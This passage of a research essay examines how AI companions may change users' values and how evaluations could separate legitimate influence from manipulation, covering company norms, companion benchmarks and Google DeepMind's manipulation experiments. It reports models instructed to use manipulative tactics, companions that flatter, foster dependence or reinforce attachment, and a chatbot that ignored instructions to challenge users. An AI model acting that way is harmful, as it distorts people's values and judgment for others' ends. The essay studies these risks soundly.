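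Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, "epistemic integrity", separates Bob from Diana better. It requires that the AI not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Conspiracy theories would normally violate it, but a nudge to exercise need not. The constraint captures only part of the honest-means condition, because a guilt trip can work without any false belief. It also excludes moral disagreement, so it would cover what Chitra's companion told her about the history of scripture but not the companion's view of what she owes her parents.

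### Hindsight and open options

People regret things they enjoyed at the time and are grateful for things they resisted, so it seems reasonable to ask for their verdict later. Kanwal and Tran require that a person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged at the end of some period, stay below a set level. A company that offers an AI companion might ask users after a year whether they are glad of how the conversations affected them.

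This would catch effects that wear off and leave regret, which ratings of single replies miss. It wouldn't catch successful manipulation, because people whose values have been changed may approve of the change, as Beth approves of her implanted values. Bob, once converted to conspiracy theories, would give his conversion the highest rating. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

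Kanwal and Tran's version is somewhat safer because it sets a limit rather than having the system maximise approval. Once the user is content enough, the companion gains nothing by making them more content. But if the user is heading for regret, the companion can meet the limit either by behaving better or by talking the user out of the regret. Hindsight is therefore more useful for investigating a companion than for training it.

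Kanwal and Tran also propose that when a system is unsure what someone wants, or the person is in conflict, it should favour actions that preserve or expand the person's options. Researchers call this "empowerment" and usually measure it by how strongly a person's actions affect which future states they reach. Kanwal and Tran add that the measure should include beliefs and preferences, because someone may have many options but have lost the ability to consider them.

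Of these targets, preserving the user's options comes closest to protecting the freedom to leave and turn back. It gives Ben's companion a reason to help him keep his friends even though he now prefers the companion, because he can't restore those friendships by himself if he changes his mind. It suits Omar less well, because he has spent two years postponing a choice and a companion trained to keep his options open might help him postpone it further. Many of the commitments people value most, such as a marriage or a religious vow, are meant to close off options. Preserving options is a good default while someone is undecided, but it should give way once they have decided.

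### The norms of a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a system that assists someone over a long period. They would train it to meet the standards of its social role, like those people expect a teacher or doctor to meet. A good general assistant, in their sketch, doesn't presume to know what a person wants, and it doesn't carry a preference over from one part of their life to another without good grounds. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without taking a position on which is best. It lets their values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

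This approach has an advantage over the eight objectives because a norm can refer to facts that scores leave out. For example, the norm "Don't push people towards beliefs you have no evidence for" distinguishes Bob from Diana. The approach is also somewhat similar to current practice. When companies ask raters which reply is more helpful or truthful, the raters apply a standard for assistants and needn't report what they would personally enjoy.

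However, a norm against manipulation presupposes an account of manipulation, so whoever writes the instructions to raters still faces the philosophical dispute. It is also unclear whether a companion should act as an assistant, a friend or a therapist. A good assistant stays agnostic about whether Chitra should leave her faith, a good friend might tell her what they think, and a good therapist would first ask what she wanted from the conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. For companions, that should include people who have stopped using them, whom a company's own data would underrepresent.

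Another, more technical proposal aims to remove the incentive to steer people. A system that adds up rewards across different situations has a reason to move the user into situations where rewards come easily, for example by persuading them to give simpler instructions. The proposal would give the system preferences within each sequence of situations but none between sequences. Such a companion would try to serve Ana well whether or not she came to care about status, without preferring either outcome. Nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. It would also remove only the motive to change her, so the companion could still change her by accident.

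### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies already write norms of this kind. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI publishes and occasionally revises the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Both documents deal with influence, autonomy and reliance, though neither is written mainly for AI companions.

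| Condition of legitimacy | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honest means | Influence people by evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only where it is accurate and relevant | Never steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, whether by manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis |
| The person's own authorship | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and support their independent thinking | Help users to explore a question and reach their own conclusions |
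| Consent | Consider whether the person would endorse their reliance on reflection | Follow the user's goals, with no procedure for agreeing to gradual change |
| Freedom to leave | Don't try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, and care about the person's other sources of support | Support users' ties to other people, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| Mutual influence | Not a requirement | Not a requirement |

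The documents agree on much, including their opposition to flattery, but they approach influence differently. The constitution gives Claude a test for itself. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch a hidden plan to keep Ana subscribed, but not a guilt trip that the model saw no reason to hide, or any influence that the model doesn't recognise as influence. OpenAI's rule against having an agenda has a similar gap, because Omar's companion can keep him fixed on surgery without an agenda, simply by praising whatever he says. The rules against flattery are more relevant to his case, but each compliment may be sincere and deserved, and the harm comes from two years of them.

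The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. The test works well for Ana because she stated her aim. Ben has never stated one, so Claude would have to guess what he would think on reflection, and his present preference for the companion would influence the guess.

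OpenAI's guidance on real-world ties, added in October 2025, requires less guessing. It applies even when a user sees the model as a companion, and it gives the model a reason to ask about Ben's friends whether or not he has complained of losing them. But following it could become intrusive for someone who is content with little company, a preference that may well be their own.

Both documents describe a good reply better than they describe good conduct over a year. A model can check whether its next message is honest, but whether it has slowly narrowed someone's life depends on hundreds of messages, many of which may no longer be available to it. Publishing a norm also doesn't establish that a model follows it. Raters who see one conversation at a time can reward a model for mentioning Ben's friends without being able to see whether he phoned them.

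## Evaluations that could tell the two kinds of change apart

Evaluators can use several existing benchmarks and experiments to check whether companions follow norms like these. Most examine only a model's replies, while a few also measure effects on the people who read them. None was designed to judge whether a change in someone's values was legitimate, but some of their methods would help.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

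*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, including "avoid value manipulation". For this behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages in which someone states an odd value that conflicts with an ordinary advantage, then asks what to do. One person will only buy hexagonal furniture, although a hexagonal set costs $18,700 and an ordinary one $8,500. Another refuses to go more than five miles from their childhood home but has been offered a dream job 1,200 miles away. A second model scored each reply on whether it helped the person act on the value or steered them towards the ordinary advantage.

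The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2%. Anthropic's scored lowest, at 25.1%, but did best across the six behaviours combined. The researchers chose odd values to keep moral and political disputes out of the test, so the test mainly measures how readily a model serves a value the user has just stated. A friend who asked whether the five-mile rule was worth losing the job might score badly, while Omar's companion, which praises surgery whenever he mentions it, would score well.

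The researchers also tested nine models from 2026 with different background instructions. Scores for avoiding value manipulation averaged 13.3 points higher with instructions to support the user's autonomy than with instructions to follow requests directly. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was 35.1 points. Because a company's instructions can make such a large difference, evaluators should test the finished companion as well as the underlying model.

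*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, 800 with eight models, of up to 12 exchanges each. A language model played one of four users, such as Ray, a widowed retiree. Depending on the condition, the user gradually treated the chatbot more like a person, grew more attached to it, came to depend on it, did all three, or did none. Two AI judges scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the user's behaviour.

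By the main judge's scores, six of the eight models were more reinforcing when the user did all three than when the user did none, and the two exceptions were Claude models. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of xAI's Grok. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost identical, but their results differed on 10 of the 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control. One judge scored 52% of replies as zero, compared with only 9% for the other. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences, and a regulator couldn't safely set a pass mark using one AI judge.

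Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained the user simulator in *CompanionBench* partly on real users' messages and gave it a hidden "disclosure gate". The simulated user reveals more after an understanding reply and withdraws if the companion judges, lectures or rushes. In their example, a woman terrified of her coming marriage opens up when the companion recognises her fear of losing her say in her own life. She answers "mm" when it calls her "sweetheart" and tells her such nerves are normal.

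Liu and colleagues tested 28 models, each in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in both Chinese and English. They separately scored "calibrated challenge", which means acknowledging someone's view before questioning it. Even the best models were relatively weak at it. Models designed for role-play finished near the bottom, and the most common failure was warmth without much substance.

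Scoring how well a model challenges users corrects a weakness of HumanAgencyBench, but a model can get someone to open up without treating their values fairly. The reply that succeeds with the frightened woman compares marriage, as she sees it, to giving up her own say. This comparison shows understanding but could also strengthen her fear. Among models of similar overall ability, those better at challenge tended to elicit less deep disclosure. A company that trained its companion to maximise disclosure might therefore train it not to challenge anyone.

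Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, come closest to scoring manipulation in a caring relationship. They generated 2,000 dialogues from templates in six categories. These include "manipulative care", in which emotional control passes for support, and "protective coercion", which uses fear or guilt to keep someone safe. Four small models rate each reply for autonomy support (A), dependency risk (D), coercion risk (C) and supportiveness (S), and a formula combines the ratings:

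U = A − D − 1.25C + 0.35S.

Their best system averaged 3.81, 2.30, 1.89 and 3.62 on the four ratings, which gives a U of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a conventionally trained model. However, the system had used the same four raters to choose among its draft replies, so it was likely to score well with them. In a small human check, one person preferred its reply in 14 of 24 examples.

Adding the ratings together also lets a reply's good qualities offset its bad ones. A reply that is one point more coercive gets the same total if it scores 1.25 points higher on supporting autonomy. A guilt trip is still unfair even if the rest of the message is helpful, so an evaluation of legitimacy should report coercion separately.

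### What simulated users leave out

Tests with simulated users are inexpensive and harm no one. They work well for testing how a companion behaves, but they can't show whether its behaviour would change a real person's values. CoMPASS instructed the model playing the user never to let its character have a realisation or turning point, even if the chatbot interpreted the character's behaviour accurately. This kept the pressure on the chatbot constant, but it also meant that a companion that helped a character such as Ray understand his loneliness would have changed him no more than one that exploited it.

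CompanionBench's simulated users do respond to the companion, but their responses partly reflect their designers' theory of how people respond. Only 2.28% of turns in the real conversations contained deep disclosure prompted by a good reply, so Liu and colleagues added synthetic examples. The theory may be right about what makes people open up, but the simulator can't provide independent evidence for it.

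Using real transcripts avoids this problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations from 12 people that showed signs of relational harm. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, confiding in it and letting it guide one's emotions tended to occur alongside dependence. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the conversations made people dependent or people who were already dependent had such conversations.

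### Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the model or read a set of cards, both of which favoured one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others had a hidden goal but were told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

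The researchers measured the model's tactics separately from their effects. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much opinions will change. The amount of change is also a poor measure of manipulation, because honest arguments change minds too.

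These experiments are also limited as evidence about companions. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, so its influence on one subject is a weak guide to its influence on another. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, among other settings, for later work. Their list of eight tactics includes false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions but omits flattery, so Omar's companion could praise him for two years without using any tactic on the list.

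### A chatbot that followed only some of its instructions

An audit can compare a chatbot's instructions with what it did. Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 messages from the trial of career reflection, in which a chatbot based on GPT-4o guided people through four days of exercises. In the larger of the trial's two studies, 72% of replies stayed within the two-sentence limit and 98% of sessions ended with the scripted closing. The chatbot was also instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its replies and challenged them in only 1.2%.

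The instructions in the smaller study didn't mention challenge, and the rate was 1.1%. The participants were also different, so the comparison isn't controlled, but asking for challenge seems to have had almost no effect. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A company would have to count challenges to find out, because a friendly conversation can seem normal without them.

The researchers also coded the participants' messages. They classified each message as exploring, committing, describing a difficulty, revising an earlier position or giving a minimal answer, and noted any insight. They rated certainty from 1 to 5 based only on the wording. "Maybe something with art, I really don't know" would get a 1, and a definite plan to apply to a nursing course in January would get a 5. Two people coded a sample, and language models whose codes agreed closely enough with theirs coded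 the rest.

The same method could track how Omar talks about surgery over two years, but the results would need careful reading because sounding sure in a conversation is evidently different from being committed afterwards. In the career trial, average certainty rose from 4.11 in the first message of a session to 4.32 in the last, yet these people ended the trial less committed to their plans than the group who wrote instead.

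The more often the chatbot asked people to decide, the more doubt they ended with. Praise had no detectable link to any outcome. When someone declined to choose, the chatbot usually asked again, and the commitments that followed were the most weakly worded. Hesitant people would therefore receive more requests, so the requests may not have caused the doubt.

### Whether a change survives disclosure

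Five further proposed tests would address legitimacy more directly. They are built around the invented cases, and nobody has validated them. Each gets some cases wrong, so it would need to be used with several of the others.

To test whether a companion changed users' values by honest means, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of its users what the company trained it to do, with examples from their own conversations, and ask all the users about their values again a month later. The other half are needed for comparison because answers drift anyway. If the informed users moved back towards their old values more than the others did, the change probably depended on their not knowing about the training. This would help measure whether people feel alienated from how a value arose, which is Christman's question. Akbulut and colleagues already end their experiments with a debrief, so asking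 participants for their opinions once more afterwards would be an easy first version.

Beth would pass the test, since she could learn everything the psychologists did to her and still approve. Ana could fail it even though her change was good. If she found out that her companion encouraged hobbies to keep her subscribed, she might give up the change out of anger at the company.

### The same request in the opposite direction

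A companion that respects Chitra's authorship of her values should help her equally well whether she is moving towards a stricter faith or leaving it. Researchers could write two versions of her with the same history and doubts about her present life, differing only in which way she leans. Raters who didn't know the study's purpose would count how often the companion offered reasons, asked open questions and challenged her. Simulated users are adequate here because the test measures only the companion's behaviour.

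If the companion challenged the stricter Chitra in 12 replies out of 100 and the doubting Chitra in 2, it would be favouring her departure, even if every reply looked fair on its own. But a companion that never challenged either of them would score perfectly for balance, as would Omar's, which would praise any ambition he named. The test would also wrongly fail a companion that helped a drinker stop but refused to help a sober person start. Researchers would have to check that the companion challenges people at all, and decide beforehand which differences are justified.

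### Reasons that someone else questions

People who hold a value for their own reasons can usually explain it to someone who doesn't share it. An interviewer with no link to the company could ask users to explain a new value, raise the best objections to it, and ask a week later how much it still matters to them. The interviewer would also ask about a value they held before using the companion, for comparison, since people often defend even their oldest values clumsily. If Chitra explains why she left her faith about as well as she explains why she values honesty, she probably thought the decision through herself.

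The interviewer should raise each objection only once, given what happened to people whom the career chatbot kept pressing. The test still favours articulate people. A man who has come to love silence may struggle to defend it, while a user whose companion has rehearsed every objection with him could win the argument without having thought about it.

### Endorsement before, after and away from the companion

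Consent and freedom to leave both depend on what users approve of at different times. At the start, researchers would ask users which changes they would welcome and which they would hate. After six months, and again after four weeks without the companion, they would ask whether users approve of how they have changed. Ana would probably approve all three times. Ben had no view at the start, and might be content while using the companion but less sure after a month away. The last measurement should come at the end of the break because, in the steering-vector trials, people were saddest when they were about to lose their chatbot.

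This test can't distinguish Chitra's case from Beth's. Both would have disapproved beforehand, and both would approve afterwards, even after a break, because a month of absence can't restore values that are gone. The break also counts unfairly against people whose good changes still need support. If a man with a drinking problem relapsed during it, his wish to stay sober would be no less his own.

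### Whether the change serves the provider

An auditor with access to the company's records could measure how each version of a companion affects revenue and users' values, then check whether the two effects are correlated. If the versions that bring in the most money also leave users caring least about their friends, that would be grounds for investigation, even if no employee intended it.

A change can profit the company and still be legitimate, for example if Ana found her new calm well worth paying for. A companion that bullied Chitra out of her faith would also pass the test, because the company probably earns nothing from that. A financial motive is a reason to apply the other tests more strictly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a change is legitimate.

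### An invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people who, like Ana, want to care less about status, and 400 who, like Ben, want company and haven't asked to change. They randomly give half of each group a companion for six months. People like Ana rate from 0 to 10 how much status matters to them, and people like Ben rate how much it matters that friends confide in one another. Then half of those with a companion take a four-week break. All the numbers are invented.

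| Group | Start | Six months | Seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Ana, companion throughout | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Like Ana, companion and then a break | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Like Ana, no companion | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Like Ben, companion throughout | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Like Ben, companion and then a break | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Like Ben, no companion | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Both groups' scores fell by 3 points, so the before and after scores alone can't be used to tell the groups apart. A limit on the size of a change wouldn't separate them either.

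The control groups show how much people would have changed anyway. Without a companion, people like Ana came to care 1 point less about status, so the companion's effect on them was 2 points (6.0 − 4.0). For people like Ben, it was 2.6 points (6.6 − 4.0). Part of the 2-point effect on people like Ana may come simply from thinking about status every evening. A written comparison like the career trial's would show how much.

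The break shows how much each change depended on continued use. Among people like Ana, 1.8 of the 2 points remained (6.0 − 4.2), but among people like Ben, only 0.4 of the 2.6 points remained (6.6 − 6.2). The companion therefore seems to have been sustaining the change in Ben's group from one evening to the next. If that group's ratings had stayed at 4.0, researchers would have needed to know whether its members still had friends to see, since people sometimes stop valuing what they can no longer have.

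Even this doesn't prove that Ana's change was legitimate, because the effects of thorough manipulation would also outlast a break. What she said at the start about what she wanted to change is stronger evidence. Together, the results show that she asked for the change, the companion contributed to it, and it doesn't depend on her continued use. They also show that Ben didn't ask for his change and that it mostly wears off. But these results are averages, so Ana herself might have changed just as much without a companion.

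### People who drop out and scales that shift

The trial assumes that everyone assigned to take a break does so. Suppose 30 of the 100 people like Ben refuse because they are too attached, and their average rating is 3.0. If the researchers count only the 70 who took the break, whose average is 6.2, the remaining effect looks like 0.4 points. If they count all 100, the average is 5.24 and the effect is about 1.4. They should therefore keep surveying people who refuse the break and compare the groups as assigned.

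Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that a trial's results also depend on who volunteers, and that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them. Field studies capture more natural use but make causes harder to isolate. Mitchell and colleagues would like models to estimate psychological traits from people's own words, which would spare users some questionnaires, but they warn that such estimates are only weak approximations without proper validation.

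The words in a questionnaire can also come to mean something different to the person answering. Ben may count the companion as a friend after a year, so he could rate friendship 7 at the start and 7 again at the end while meaning different things by it. Researchers could guard against this by asking about particular situations, such as whether he would want an old schoolfriend to tell him about a divorce. But asking every month may remind him to phone the schoolfriend, so the study itself could change him.

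### Privacy and the ethics of such trials

Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts, but still paraphrased the messages they reported, because details such as an employer or a relative's first name can identify someone. Months of conversations with a companion would contain far more of these details, including secrets about people who never agreed to take part, such as Chitra's parents. Software on the user's own phone could code the conversations and send researchers only the totals. Somebody independent should hold the results, since a system that detects Ben losing interest in his friends could also show a sales team when he is least likely to cancel.

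Ethics also limits what researchers may do to participants. Akbulut and colleagues thought it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities and told participants the truth at the end. A debrief can correct a false belief about a fund but can't repair friendships that someone let lapse over six months. Researchers could not justify assigning people to a companion designed to weaken their faith, but they could randomly assign protections, such as reminders to see friends or regular review dates, and measure whether these made unrequested changes smaller. They would also need a rule for stepping in, for example if someone's evenings with friends fell by half.

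Consent is difficult in these studies because people who know that a trial concerns their values may guard them more closely. But hiding the purpose would repeat the concealment that the disclosure test is meant to detect. A reasonable compromise is to explain the purpose and the possible changes at the start, and withhold only which version of the companion each person has.
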